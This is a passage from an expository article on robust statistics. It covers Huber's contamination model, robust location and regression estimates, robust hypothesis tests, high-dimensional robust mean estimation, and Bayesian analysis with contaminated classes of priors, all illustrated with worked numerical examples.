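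Another option, Huber's "Proposal 2", estimates the center and spread together. *A Unified Framework for Robust Blinded Sample Size Re-estimation* (2026) applies it to clinical trials in which statisticians revise the number of participants midway, without knowing who received the treatment. In its simulations, the outcomes of 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the treatment group come from a different distribution than those of the rest.

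Those simulated patients represent real people whose responses were recorded correctly, so whether to call them contamination depends on the aim. Uehara separates cases in which extreme values come from distorted records from cases in which a minority responds differently. The data look much the same, but the first case calls for giving the extremes less weight and the second for modelling the minority. *Robust Estimation* makes a similar exception for quantities such as income, because clipping the few enormous incomes gives the wrong average for the population.

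### What more data cannot settle

Huber's main result assumes that gross errors are distributed symmetrically about the center, but errors such as misplaced decimal points may not be. If the contaminating distribution H can be asymmetric, collecting more data eventually stops improving the estimate.

The mean can then be wrong by any amount, as the previous section's reading of one million showed. The median does much better. Its worst case puts all the bad readings far out on one side, say the right. The median of the mixture is the point b with half of the probability below it, and all of that half must come from good readings, so

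(1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2.

When ε = 0.1, Φ(b) = 0.556, so the shift b is 0.14 standard deviations of the good readings. The shift is 0.066 at ε = 0.05 and 0.32 at ε = 0.2.

No method can have a smaller worst-case error. Suppose two normal curves have standard deviation 1 and centers at −0.14 and 0.14, and an outline follows the higher curve at each point. The area under the outline is 10/9, so multiplying its height by 0.9 gives a probability density. That density equals nine tenths of the left curve plus contamination on the right, and also nine tenths of the right curve plus contamination on the left. A laboratory with unlimited readings from it couldn't tell whether the true center is −0.14 or 0.14, so any estimate would be off by at least 0.14 in one of the two cases.

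With a hundred readings, the standard error of the median under the worst contamination is about 0.14, the same as the possible shift. With ten thousand readings, the standard error falls to 0.014 but the possible shift is still 0.14, so a confidence interval that reflects only the standard error would be far too narrow. Klooster and Nielsen object on these grounds to the usual practice of computing intervals as if the data were uncontaminated.

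Statisticians often describe a robust method by its breakdown point, the share of arbitrary readings that an estimate can withstand before its error becomes unlimited. It is 0 for the mean and one half for the median. But a high breakdown point guarantees little accuracy. With 40% bad readings, the median's error stays bounded but can be nearly one standard deviation. Huber thought it as foolish to insist uncritically on a breakdown point near 50% as to use a method whose breakdown point is below 5%.

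If contamination can be asymmetric, bias matters as well as variance. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, allowed H to be asymmetric and looked for estimates that minimize a combination of bias and variance. Their criterion fits real errors better than Huber's original one, though the bias has the same lower limit.

Tukey's estimator can avoid that limit if the bad readings lie ever farther from the center as the sample grows. Its score rises at first and then returns to zero, usually at 4.685 spreads from the center, so a reading beyond that distance has no influence. Under this assumption, Klooster and Nielsen prove that the estimator converges to the true center despite lopsided contamination, while the median and Huber's estimate don't. In the example with the two curves, the bad readings lie among the good ones, so no choice of score can separate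 the two.

With the usual setting and a known spread, Tukey's estimator needs about 53% of the readings to be good, slightly more than the median needs. If the spread is unknown, it also needs a reliable estimate of it. Klooster and Nielsen show that the median absolute deviation and the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the data) both stay wrong under contamination, however large the sample. They see more promise in least trimmed squares, which uses the subset of readings, of a chosen size, that best fits a single center.

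The limit also applies to estimating a whole density built from many normal curves, a problem Jung and Gao (2026) study in *Sharp Inequalities between Total Variation and Hellinger Distances for Gaussian Mixtures*. Under contamination, the best achievable error, in a standard measure of the distance between distributions, stays close to ε once the sample is large enough.

### Which clean distributions fit the data

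The two curves raise a more general question. Suppose an analyst has so much data that the observed distribution P is known exactly, and that at most a share ε of it is bad. Then P = (1 − ε)P0 + εQ, with P0 and Q both unknown. Because εQ(A) can't be negative, every event A satisfies

P0(A) ≤ P(A)/(1 − ε).

As with the contamination class itself, the condition is also sufficient if it holds for every event. The clean distribution can therefore be any distribution whose density is at most 1/(1 − ε) times the observed density.

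Bounding the clean distribution from contaminated data reverses the earlier calculation, which started from a known base distribution. The two calculations give different bounds. If the observed shares of three categories are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and ε is 0.1, the clean share lies between 0.667 and 0.778 for the first category, between 0.111 and 0.222 for the second, and between 0 and 0.111 for the third, whose observations could all be errors. When (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) was the known base distribution, the bounds for the third category were 0.09 and 0.19. Applying the previous section's formulas to observed frequencies with bad entries wrongly treats those frequencies as the clean distribution.

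The bounds on the clean mean are trimmed averages. To find the largest possible clean mean, the analyst treats the lowest share ε of the data as bad and averages the rest. Dropping the highest share ε gives the smallest possible mean. For example, if the full distribution consisted of the ten readings 9.1, 9.4, 9.6, 9.8, 9.9, 10.1, 10.2, 10.4, 10.7 and 100, with ε = 0.1, dropping the 100 would give a lower bound of 9.91, and dropping the 9.1 would give an upper bound of 20.01. The upper bound looks absurd only because we assume that a genuine reading can't be 100, which the data alone don't establish.

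Assumptions about the clean distribution narrow the range quickly. Suppose the observed distribution is exactly the standard normal curve, again with ε = 0.1. The trimmed averages then allow a clean mean anywhere between −0.195 and 0.195. If the clean distribution has to be a normal curve of unknown spread, the limits are about −0.10 and 0.10. If its spread has to be 1, only 0 is left. (The shift of 0.14 belongs to a different observed distribution, the one that hides the center best.)

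Ordinary trimming drops readings from both ends, giving a single estimate that is a compromise between the two extreme cases. Tukey preferred to pull the extreme readings in to the nearest remaining ones, to reduce their influence without removing them. He named this Winsorizing, after Charles Winsor. Huber recalls the odd discovery, a few years later, that trimming does exactly what Winsorizing was supposed to do.

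### Choosing between two hypotheses

A single contaminated reading can also change the result of a test. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that if the readings either all come from a distribution p or all come from a distribution q, the best test multiplies their likelihood ratios q(x)/p(x) and compares the product with a cut-off. If p is the standard normal curve and q is the same curve centered at 1, the ratio for a reading x is e^(x − 0.5). A reading of 0 gives 0.61, which slightly favors p. A reading of 10 gives about 13,400, which cancels nineteen readings of 0.

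Huber's 1965 paper solved the problem by clipping the ratio between a lower and an upper threshold. As Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, recount, the clipped test has the best possible worst case. It is also the ordinary likelihood ratio test for a least favorable pair, p* from the contamination class of p and q* from that of q. With c as the upper threshold,

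p*(x) = (1 − ε)p(x) where q(x)/p(x) < c,
p*(x) = (1 − ε)q(x)/c where q(x)/p(x) ≥ c.

The distribution p* places its contamination on readings that would normally favor q too strongly, in amounts that make each of them provide the same limited evidence for q. Similarly, q* places its contamination on readings that would normally favor p too strongly, which limits their evidence at the lower threshold. The thresholds, like k, are determined by the requirement that each distribution have total probability 1.

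For the two normal curves and ε = 0.05, the thresholds are about 2.6 and 0.39. Readings above 1.45 count as 1.45, and readings below −0.45 count as −0.45. Two readings of 0 now outweigh a reading of 10. The method stops working when ε reaches about 0.28, because the two contamination classes start to overlap. Beyond that, the same distribution could arise under either hypothesis, and no amount of data can separate the hypotheses.

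Huber and Strassen (1973), in *Minimax tests and the Neyman-Pearson lemma for capacities*, extended the result beyond contamination. Under some technical conditions, a least favorable pair exists whenever the lower probabilities of both sets are 2-monotone, so total-variation neighborhoods have one too. 2-monotonicity again guarantees that a single distribution can be the worst case for many events at once. Here the events are all the rejection regions that a tester might choose, so one pair serves for every cut-off.

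The clipped test's thresholds are solutions of equations, and for sixty years nobody had a simple formula for how many readings the test needs. Vallinayagam and colleagues explain why one may not exist. They define the sample size as the smallest number of readings for which the worst-case probabilities of the two possible mistakes add up to less than a constant such as 1/10. They then construct a pair of distributions on three outcomes for which a tiny relative increase in ε multiplies the sample size by a factor that grows like a power of the original sample size.

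Underestimating ε can be worse. For some pairs of distributions, the two error probabilities of a test designed for slightly too little contamination add up to nearly 1 as the data accumulate, so the test does about as well as always choosing p. This can happen because the test sums the logarithms of the clipped ratios, and a little extra contamination can change the sign of their average under one hypothesis, so that more readings make the wrong decision more likely.

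These examples are specially constructed, and the paper also shows that sufficiently small contamination leaves the required sample size essentially unchanged. The exact type of contamination also has a limited effect. Total-variation contamination with a given ε needs at most a constant times as many readings as ordinary contamination with 2ε, and an adversary who sees the whole sample before corrupting it is hardly stronger than one who doesn't. A tester who is unsure about ε should therefore design the test for the largest plausible value, even though the extra data may be expensive.

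### Many dimensions

A data set may record hundreds of quantities for each case. If it records d of them, the center is a point with d coordinates. Estimating the center by taking the median of each coordinate separately can become very inaccurate as d grows. If ε is 0.1 and every bad case has very large values in all coordinates, each median moves by 0.14. The estimate is then 0.14√d from the true center, which is 1.4 for 100 coordinates and 14 for 10,000.

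Such a large error is avoidable. If the data were projected onto the diagonal along which the bad cases lie, the median of the projections would be off by only 0.14. The coordinatewise median uses only the projections onto the coordinate axes, but Tukey proposed a median that uses every direction. Each hyperplane through a candidate center leaves some share of the cases on either side, and the Tukey median is the point for which the smallest such share is largest. Loh gives an error bound that works out to 0.52 in any number of dimensions for ε = 0.1 and unlimited data. However, the computing time grows like n^(d − 1), which is 10²⁷ steps for a thousand cases with ten coordinates.

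*Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) describes a line of work, begun in 2016, that produced faster algorithms for estimating means robustly. These algorithms run in polynomial time, meaning their running time grows only as a power of the size of the data. The same work replaced results for infinitely large samples with explicit error bounds for finite ones.

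One of these algorithms, the filter developed by Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues, uses the fact that bad cases that shift the mean substantially also raise the variance in the direction of the shift. In 100 dimensions, a good case with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate typically lies about 10 from the center. Bad cases can lie at the same distance, so none looks unusual on its own. If they make up a tenth of the data and all lie at the same point, they move the mean by 1, but they also raise the variance along their common direction from 1 to about 10. The filter finds the direction with the largest variance, removes cases that lie far out along it, and repeats until no direction has a suspiciously large variance. The ordinary mean of the remaining cases is then accurate.

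For normal data with a known spread, the filter's error is of order ε√log(1/ε), slightly above the order ε that the Tukey median achieves, and it needs a number of cases proportional to d log d. The filter also works under strong contamination, in which an adversary inspects the sample and then replaces any share ε of it. *Efficient Robust Constrained Signal Detection via Kolmogorov Width Approximations* (2026), which studies detecting a weak signal in many dimensions, describes inference under strong contamination as significantly harder than under Huber's model. The finding that the type of contamination hardly matters in testing does not take computing time into account. Vallinayagam and colleagues cite a 2017 result that, for a normal mean in many dimensions, broad families of efficient algorithms can need vastly more data under total-variation contamination than under Huber's.

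Regression, which predicts a response from a set of inputs, shows the same tension between what the data allow and what a computer can do. If both inputs and responses can be contaminated, the best achievable error is of order σ(√(p/n) + ε), where σ is the spread of the noise, p the number of inputs and n the number of cases. The ε term does not shrink as n grows. Polynomial-time algorithms come close to this error.

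Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, ask what changes if the inputs are clean and only a share ε of the responses is bad. A survey might have reliable ages and addresses but unreliable answers, for instance. An earlier paper had claimed to prove that clean inputs don't help. They show that its proof was wrong, and that the second term can shrink to

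ε / √log(nε²/p + e).

With a single input, the method uses only the cases in which the input is large. A bad response shifts the fitted line, and the farther the case lies from zero, the less that shift changes the slope. When the inputs are clean, an extreme input is known to be genuine, so the analyst can rely on it. The estimate improves slowly as cases are added. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives 0.033 for a million cases and 0.021 for a trillion, leaving out constant factors.

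With many inputs, the method takes too long because it has to search every possible direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues give evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on an error of order σε. So with many inputs, having clean inputs probably doesn't remove the lower limit on the error in practice.

A weaker form of contamination is oblivious contamination, in which the bad responses have nothing to do with the inputs. The error can then go to zero even when most of the responses are bad, because errors unrelated to the inputs can't tilt the line in any particular direction. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025) is one of several papers that find a gap in this case too. According to Diakonikolas and colleagues, the gap is at most quadratic in the oblivious case but larger than any polynomial in theirs. They also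 point out that the oblivious assumption is very restrictive in practice. For example, people may misreport their income more often when it is high.

Contamination does extra damage when readings depend on one another. In a time series where each state depends on the previous one, a bad observation spoils two steps, the one into it and the one out of it, so 5% bad observations can spoil 10% of the steps. In *RobustLDS*, Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi (2026) adapt least trimmed squares to this setting by keeping a step only if both of its observations look clean. Their error bound is for a related estimator, and it includes a term that doesn't shrink as the series gets longer if the share of bad observations stays fixed. They think the bound could be improved for estimating only the rule that links one state to the next.

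In *High-Dimensional Statistics*, Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) describe weaknesses in the evidence about computing limits. One kind of evidence covers algorithms that use only approximate averages over the data, and another covers algorithms that compute low-degree polynomials from the data. Diakonikolas and colleagues use both kinds, each of which covers most methods in use but not every possible algorithm. Based on the first kind, efficient methods for one problem with four-dimensional arrays would need at least p³ cases, but a known method succeeds with about p². A method with polynomial running time can also be impractical. Some of the strongest algorithms in this area could need about a petabyte of memory for a problem with 100 variables, even at degree 6.

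## Updating a contaminated prior on data

The last section covered contaminated data. Here we assume the data are sound but the prior is uncertain, so the contamination class is a set of priors.

According to Sivaganesan (1993), in *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval for Priors*, the statistician I. J. Good was the first to argue that prior information is usually too vague for a single distribution and needs a class of them. For example, an engineer who thinks a cracked seal is "unlikely" has no good reason to prefer a probability of 0.2 to 0.25. Huber's 1973 paper made the idea computable for contamination classes. In 1984, James Berger argued that statisticians should routinely use classes of priors, because the choice of a single prior is often arbitrary. According to *A Novel Bayes' Theorem for Upper Probabilities* (Caprio, Sale and colleagues, 2023), Berger's view was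 that an ideal precise model exists but we may not know it precisely, so the analyst should collect the plausible priors and compute the posterior for each.

Berger also proposed that an answer is good only if it is close to the Bayesian answer for every reasonable prior and every reasonable model of the data. *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics* (Lavine, 1987) takes this standard as its starting point.

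### Update every prior, then report the range

The procedure has two steps. Apply Bayes' rule to each prior in the class, then report the smallest and largest posterior probabilities.

For the engineer's pump, the prior probability of a cracked seal ranges from 0.16 to 0.36, and the alarm sounds with probability 0.8 if the seal is cracked and 0.2 if it is intact. After an alarm, the lowest prior gives a posterior of 0.128/(0.128 + 0.168) = 0.43 and the highest gives 0.288/(0.288 + 0.128) = 0.69, compared with 0.5 under the uncontaminated prior. If the alarm stays silent, the posterior ranges from 0.05 to 0.12.

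The prior range was 0.20 wide. It widens to 0.26 if the alarm sounds and narrows to 0.08 if it doesn't. Data can therefore widen the bounds as well as narrow them, and Lavine warns that the same class of priors can give a small range for one data set and a large one for another.

### Huber's formula

With two possible states, checking the two extreme priors is enough to bound the posterior probability. When the unknown quantity θ can be any number, there are infinitely many extreme priors to check, but Huber's formula gives the bounds in one step.

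Write ℓ(θ) for the likelihood, m for its average under the base prior, and P0(A | x) for the posterior probability that the base prior gives to a set A of values after data x. Let u be the average of the likelihood under the contamination Q, counting only values inside A, and let v be the same average counting only values outside A. Bayes' rule then gives

P(A | x) = ((1 − ε)m P0(A | x) + εu) / ((1 − ε)m + εu + εv).

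This fraction rises with u and falls with v. To make it as large as possible, Q should put nothing outside A, which makes v zero, and should put all its weight on the value inside A with the highest likelihood. If s is the highest likelihood inside A and t is the highest outside it,

upper posterior probability of A = ((1 − ε)m P0(A | x) + εs) / ((1 − ε)m + εs),
lower posterior probability of A = (1 − ε)m P0(A | x) / ((1 − ε)m + εt).

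In the lower formula, Q puts all its weight on the value outside A with the highest likelihood. For the pump, m = 0.32, s = 0.8 and t = 0.2, which give an upper bound of 0.69 and a lower bound of 0.43.

Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, write the lower bound in a form that is easier to interpret:

lower posterior probability of A = P0(A | x) / (1 + (ε/(1 − ε)) × t/m).

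In the ratio t/m, t is the probability of the data under the best-fitting value outside A, and m is their average probability under the base prior. If t is much larger than m, the lower bound is low, however large P0(A | x) is.

The formulas also show why the worst prior is rarely the most extreme one. Lavine gives an example in which a trial succeeds with probability 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, and the prior weights on these values are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. After one failure, the next trial has a 0.129 chance of success. Moving the weight on 0.8 to 0.9 lowers that chance to 0.122, even though 0.9 is a higher success rate, because it makes the observed failure so unlikely that Bayes' rule removes most of the weight we moved there. The worst contamination therefore balances how much a value changes the answer against how well it fits the data.

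### The general theorem

Wasserman and Kadane extended the calculation to other classes of priors in 1990. Let a be the upper expectation of the likelihood counted only inside A, and b the lower expectation of the likelihood counted only outside A. Then

upper posterior probability of A ≤ a/(a + b).

This bound is valid for every class, because no prior in the class can exceed the largest a or fall below the smallest b. It can be loose because the prior that achieves the largest a may not achieve the smallest b.

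Suppose there are only two candidate priors on three hypotheses, (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.2, 0, 0.8), and the data have likelihoods 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1 under those hypotheses. For the first hypothesis, the largest value of prior times likelihood is a = 0.25, from the first prior. The smallest total for the other two hypotheses is b = 0.08, from the second prior. The upper bound on the first hypothesis's posterior probability is a/(a + b) = 0.25/0.33 = 0.76, but the two priors give posteriors of 0.36 and 0.56. The bound is loose because a and b come from different priors.

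Wasserman and Kadane replace a and b with Choquet integrals, the step-by-step sums introduced earlier, so their bound requires only the upper and lower prior probabilities. For some classes this loosens the bound further. In the example, the integral that replaces b is 0.05 instead of 0.08, which raises the bound to 0.83.

The bound is exact when the upper prior probability is 2-alternating, the counterpart of 2-monotonicity for upper probabilities. The Choquet integrals then equal a and b, and a single prior achieves both extremes. Under contamination, this is the prior in Huber's formula.

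Caprio and colleagues prove that the posterior bounds are also 2-alternating, so an analyst can apply the theorem to them again when new data arrive. But the set of distributions that the bounds define can be larger than the set of actual posteriors, so a second update from the bounds alone can give bounds that are too wide. Updating the original class on all the data at once avoids this.

### A measurement with normal errors

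Suppose one reading x measures θ with a normal error of variance 1, and the base prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Suppose also that ε = 0.1 and the contamination can be any distribution. The base posterior is normal with mean 2x/3 and variance 2/3, so the usual 95% interval is 2x/3 ± 1.6.

For a reading of 1, the usual interval runs from −0.93 to 2.27, and m, the density that the base prior gives to a reading of 1, is 0.195. The most likely value outside the interval lies just above 2.27 and has likelihood 0.179. The lower posterior probability of the interval is therefore

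(0.9 × 0.195 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.195 + 0.1 × 0.179) = 0.86.

The likelihood inside the interval is highest at 1, where it is 0.399, and the same arithmetic gives an upper probability of 0.96. The interval's probability is therefore between 0.86 and 0.96, compared with 0.95 under the ordinary analysis.

The prior mean of θ had no finite bounds, but after the reading the posterior mean lies between 0.58 and 0.83. The base prior alone gives 0.67. The contaminations that reach the lower and upper limits put their weight near θ = −0.2 and θ = 1.9, respectively. Weight on θ = 100 would have almost no effect, because a reading of 1 would be extremely unlikely if θ were 100.

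The table repeats the calculation for other data. Its middle column gives the posterior weight of the contamination that produces the lower bound. The contamination's prior weight is 0.1 in every row. The lower bound is 0.95 times the remaining posterior weight, which belongs to the base posterior.

| Data | Usual 95% interval | Weight of the worst contamination afterwards | Lower probability | Upper probability |
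|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading, 1 | −0.93 to 2.27 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| One reading, 3 | 0.40 to 3.60 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| One reading, 5 | 1.73 to 4.93 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.996 |
| 100 readings, mean 1 | 0.80 to 1.19 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 readings, mean 1 | 0.980 to 1.020 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.998 |

### When the reading contradicts the prior

The first three rows differ only in how well the reading agrees with the base prior, which implies that readings are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.73. Under that distribution, a reading of 3 has a density of 0.051, about a quarter of the density at 1. A contamination with its weight at 3.6 gives the reading about six times that density, so Bayes' rule raises the contamination's share of the mixture from 0.1 to 0.42. Pericchi describes the same effect for neighbourhoods of a prior in general, which become more imprecise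 when data and prior disagree.

This widening is a useful warning that the ordinary analysis does not give. The variance of the base posterior is 2/3 whatever the reading is, so a reading of 5 produces an interval of the same width as a reading of 1. The interval for a reading of 5 is centred on 3.33, a value that neither the prior nor the reading supports, and it does not contain 5. The contaminated analysis gives that interval a probability anywhere from 0.07 to nearly 1, and an analyst who sees such a range knows to re-examine the prior.

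Some of the widening comes from the choice of interval. Al-Labadi and Evans study intervals made of the values whose probability the data increase by the largest factor, which in this example are the values nearest the reading. They prove that, among all sets with the same base posterior probability of at least one half, these intervals have the narrowest range of posterior probability under arbitrary contamination. For a reading of 3, their 95% interval runs from 0.66 to 5.34. Its probability lies between 0.90 and 0.97, compared with 0.55 and 0.97 for the previous interval, but it is almost 50% longer.

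### Why more data can make it worse

The last two rows of the table are harder to accept. As more readings with the same mean are collected, the lower probability of the usual interval falls from 0.86 to 0.71 with 100 readings and to 0.24 with 10,000. With a million it would be about 0.03. The extra readings should make the conclusion firmer, since a sample mean of 1 is well within what the base prior predicted and so does not conflict with it.

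This happens because the interval narrows as fast as the likelihood does. With n readings, the likelihood is a normal curve in θ with standard deviation 1/√n, and its peak height grows like √n. The end of the usual interval lies about two of these standard deviations from the peak, where the curve is still about 15% of its full height. The likelihood just outside the interval, t, therefore also grows like √n, but m settles at about 0.22, the density of the base prior at θ = 1, because the base prior spreads its weight over a wide range. The ratio t/m is 0.9 for one reading, 3.0 for a hundred and 27 for ten thousand.

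If a prior put a tenth of its weight on 1.0195 before anyone took a reading, Bayes' rule would increase that weight, because 1.0195 fits the readings very well. Arbitrary contamination allows that tenth to go on any value, so the class always contains a prior that favors a value fitting the data this well, whatever the data turn out to be. The interval that Al-Labadi and Evans recommend doesn't help here, because with this many readings it is almost the same as the usual one.

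This problem does not arise for a fixed interval. With a sample mean of 1 again, the lower probability that θ lies between 0.5 and 1.5 is 0.36 after one reading, 0.75 after ten and above 0.9999 after a hundred. The nearest value outside the interval is 0.5 from the sample mean, so its likelihood relative to the peak is e^(−n/8), which falls far faster than √n grows. The lower probability of any fixed interval that contains the true value in its interior also approaches 1 as n grows.

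The posterior mean is also stable, since with 10,000 readings no contamination can move it by more than about 0.015. But contamination destroys confidence in a statement as fine as the precision of the data, such as "θ is within 0.02 of 1".

Instead of finding the whole range of posterior means, some statisticians compute how quickly the posterior mean changes as ε rises from zero. This popular shortcut gives the wrong impression of how the range shrinks with more data. Sivaganesan (1996), in *Asymptotics of Some Local and Global Robustness Measures*, reviews Paul Gustafson's finding that under arbitrary contamination this rate does not go to zero as the sample grows, although the actual ranges do for most classes of priors. In the normal example the rate settles at about 1.1. Multiplying it by ε = 0.1 gives a possible shift of 0.11 after 10,000 readings, about seven times the true limit.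 The rate is reliable only when ε is too small for the contamination to compete with the base prior, and after 10,000 readings 0.1 is not small enough. Sivaganesan shows that the rate does go to zero if the contaminations have densities below a common limit.

An analyst who wants to keep arbitrary contamination can widen the interval. *Optimal robust credible sets for contaminated priors* (Sivaganesan, Berliner and Berger, 1993) derives the smallest set that has at least the required posterior probability under every prior in the class. In the running example with 100 readings, an interval of 1 ± 0.275 keeps a lower probability of 0.95, compared with ± 0.196 for the usual interval. With 10,000 readings, it takes ± 0.035 instead of ± 0.020. The extra width, measured in standard errors, grows only like the square root of log n, so the interval still shrinks toward the true value.

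An alternative is to let the data pick one prior from the class, the one under which the observed data were most probable. Berger and Berliner spent most of their 1986 paper on this approach. It works badly in the example when arbitrary contamination is allowed. The selected prior puts the free tenth of its probability exactly on the sample mean, and after 10,000 readings the posterior probability that θ exactly equals the sample mean is 0.95. The approach needs a class that excludes such priors, for example by allowing only symmetric, single-peaked contaminations.

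### Doubt about the likelihood

The results so far assume an exact likelihood. Pericchi considers imprecision in the data model typically more important than imprecision in the prior, but prefers to handle it by comparing and testing models. Caprio and colleagues instead extend Wasserman and Kadane's theorem to a set of likelihoods. To compute the upper posterior probability of A, they use the highest likelihood in the set for each parameter value in A and the lowest for each value outside A.

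Suppose the pump's sensor detects a crack with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 and gives a false alarm with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. With the prior range of 0.16 to 0.36, the probability of a crack after an alarm is between 0.31 and 0.84, compared with 0.43 to 0.69 under the exact likelihood.

In *Robust Predictive Uncertainty and Double Descent in Contaminated Bayesian Random Features*, Caprio, Papagiannouli and colleagues (2026) study a regression method that passes the inputs through many randomly chosen nonlinear functions and fits a weighted sum of the results. They contaminate both the prior and the likelihood, with an ε-contaminated normal prior on the weights and an η-contaminated normal likelihood on the responses. They prove that the lower predictive density of a new response is at most 1 − η times the ordinary one, and use this bound to build a practical interval. With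 η = 0.02, a lower probability of 0.95 requires the ordinary 97% interval, which extends 2.16 standard deviations on either side instead of 1.96.

The true lower density can be smaller than the bound, and the interval is then too short. The bound doesn't involve ε, yet one awkward reading in the normal example raised the weight of the contamination from 0.1 to 0.42. Caprio and colleagues offer the approximation for moderate contamination, but a moderate ε before the data doesn't guarantee a moderate weight afterwards.

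They also suggest setting η to an upper limit on the expected fraction of corrupted observations. That works for the single response they want to predict, but not for the training data, because their likelihood class contaminates the joint distribution of all the responses. If each of 100 responses independently has a 5% chance of being corrupted, the chance that none of them is corrupted is only 0.6%, so the corresponding η for the whole data set is 0.994.

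### Plausible priors or a plausible class

Whether the lower probability of 0.24 is a concern depends on how the class of priors is interpreted. Pericchi, following 1991 work with Walley, distinguishes sensitivity analysis, in which every prior in the class must be reasonable, from the collective prior, in which only the class as a whole must be. The calculations are nearly the same under both.

In a sensitivity analysis, the range measures how much sensible people disagree. Nobody using the range this way would include a prior that puts a tenth of its weight on the single point 1.0195, so the 0.24 reflects a badly chosen class of priors more than the evidence. The natural response is to exclude such priors. Sivaganesan, for example, admits only priors with a single peak in the same place as the base prior's, which narrows the range for a reading of 3 from 0.55–0.97 to 0.86–0.96.

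Priors with weight on a single point aren't always absurd. Many people would give real weight to the hypothesis that a treatment has exactly no effect. Suppose this hypothesis has prior probability one half and the other half can go anywhere, which is a contamination class with ε = 0.5 around a point mass at zero. If a result just reaches the 5% significance level, at 1.96 standard errors from zero, the posterior probability of the hypothesis is still at least 0.13. Pericchi cites a 1987 paper in which Berger and Thomas Sellke argued from such bounds that a p-value like this is not a measure of the evidence against the hypothesis. The bound is persuasive because it holds for every prior on the alternatives.

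Pericchi describes the goal under the collective interpretation as "a reasonable class of priors and not a class of reasonable priors". Walley rejected Berger's assumption of an ideal precise prior, and saw no compelling reason to treat only some of the distributions between the bounds as plausible.

This interpretation suits someone who wants to express near-ignorance. Pericchi and Walley's example for a normal measurement is the set of all double-exponential priors (two exponential curves back to back) of a fixed width, with every possible centre. The data can't conflict with this set, because its position relative to every possible reading is the same. A contamination class has a definite centre, so it can't express near-ignorance, at least when ε is small.

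The 0.24 may be unreasonable even under the collective interpretation. As a betting price, it means that after 10,000 consistent readings a person would pay no more than 0.24 for a ticket worth 1 if θ lies in the usual interval, and would demand 0.998 to sell one. Someone who finds those prices unreasonable should conclude that the class as a whole is unreasonable. Walley accepts such caution in exchange for a guarantee about how often the method misleads.

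## Limiting what the unknown part may be

Arbitrary contamination admits priors that nobody would hold, such as the one with a tenth of its weight on the single value 1.0195. The economists Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019) make the same objection to large sets of priors in general, which can include, for example, a prior that gives an extreme scenario probability one. Bonhomme (2019), in *Discussion of "Estimation under Ambiguity"*, adds that the worst case over a large class may be uninformative.

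Restricting the contamination, Q, narrows the bounds. But the restriction is also a belief about the unknown quantity, so the narrower bounds hold only for someone who shares that belief.

### Priors with a single peak

Besides arbitrary contaminations, Berger and Berliner studied two restricted classes. The first contains only contaminations that are symmetric and unimodal, meaning that the density has one peak and never rises as it moves away from it. The second contains contaminations of any shape that leave the whole prior, base and contamination together, with a single peak. Sivaganesan and Berger (1989), in *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations*, then found the ranges of the posterior mean, the posterior variance and the probability of a set for unimodal and symmetric unimodal contaminations.

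If someone thinks that θ is probably near 0 and that values farther from 0 are less plausible, they have good reason to accept a single peak at 0. A spike at 1.0195 contradicts that belief, because it makes 1.0195 more likely than 1.01.

The table gives the range of posterior probability for the usual 95% interval in the earlier normal example, with a base prior of mean 0 and variance 2, measurement errors of variance 1, and ε = 0.1. In the last three rows, the peak has to be at 0.

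| Allowed contaminations | Reading of 1 | Reading of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.86–0.96 | 0.55–0.97 |
| Any that leave the whole prior with a single peak | 0.91–0.96 | 0.79–0.97 |
| Single-peaked | 0.94–0.96 | 0.89–0.96 |
| Single-peaked and symmetric | 0.94–0.96 | 0.91–0.96 |

The restrictions mostly raise the lower limits. For a reading of 3, the usual interval ends at 3.60, and contamination does the most damage just beyond that point. A spike can sit there, but a single-peaked density that is high just beyond 3.60 must be at least as high everywhere between 0 and 3.60, so much of its weight falls inside the interval and supports it.

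The restriction also fixes the odd behavior in large samples. After 10,000 readings with mean 1, the usual interval had a lower probability of 0.24 under arbitrary contamination. The lower probability rises to 0.93 if the whole prior must have a single peak at 0. The worst prior under this restriction is flat from 0 to 0.98, just outside the interval, and drops at that point.

Limiting the unknown part also tightens bounds in hypothesis testing. If a hypothesis of exactly no effect has prior probability one half and the other half can be distributed in any way, a result at the 5% significance level leaves the hypothesis with a posterior probability of at least 0.13. Requiring the other half to be symmetric and single-peaked around zero raises that minimum to 0.29, so the evidence against the hypothesis looks even weaker.

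The bounds still show when the reading contradicts the prior. For a reading of 5, the lower limit is 0.63 with symmetric single-peaked contaminations and 0.07 with arbitrary ones. But these classes assume that the base prior's peak is in the right place, so they are unsuitable for anyone who thinks it might be in the wrong place.

### Searching a few interval endpoints

These classes contain infinitely many priors, but the smallest and largest values of a posterior probability can be found by searching over a single number, the half-width of an interval. This works because any symmetric density with a single peak at 0 is a mixture of uniform distributions on intervals centered at 0, so each extreme occurs at one of these uniform distributions or at a spike at 0.

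Sivaganesan proved a similar result in 1993 for the looser class, in which only the whole prior needs a single peak. The base density, scaled down by 1 − ε, is like a hill, and the contamination is like earth added to its slope. The earth has to form a level terrace to avoid creating a second peak. The terrace is as high as the slope at its inner end, and the amount of earth, ε, then determines where its outer end lies.

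The prior that gives an interval its highest posterior probability has one flat stretch in its density created by the contamination, so the search again runs over one number. The prior that gives the lowest has up to two flat stretches, on opposite sides of the interval. Two stretches have four endpoints, and because the total probability of the contamination is fixed, only three can be chosen freely. Often there is only one stretch, which leaves a single number to search over. If a stretch includes the peak, its height can also vary, up to a cap that the analyst sets.

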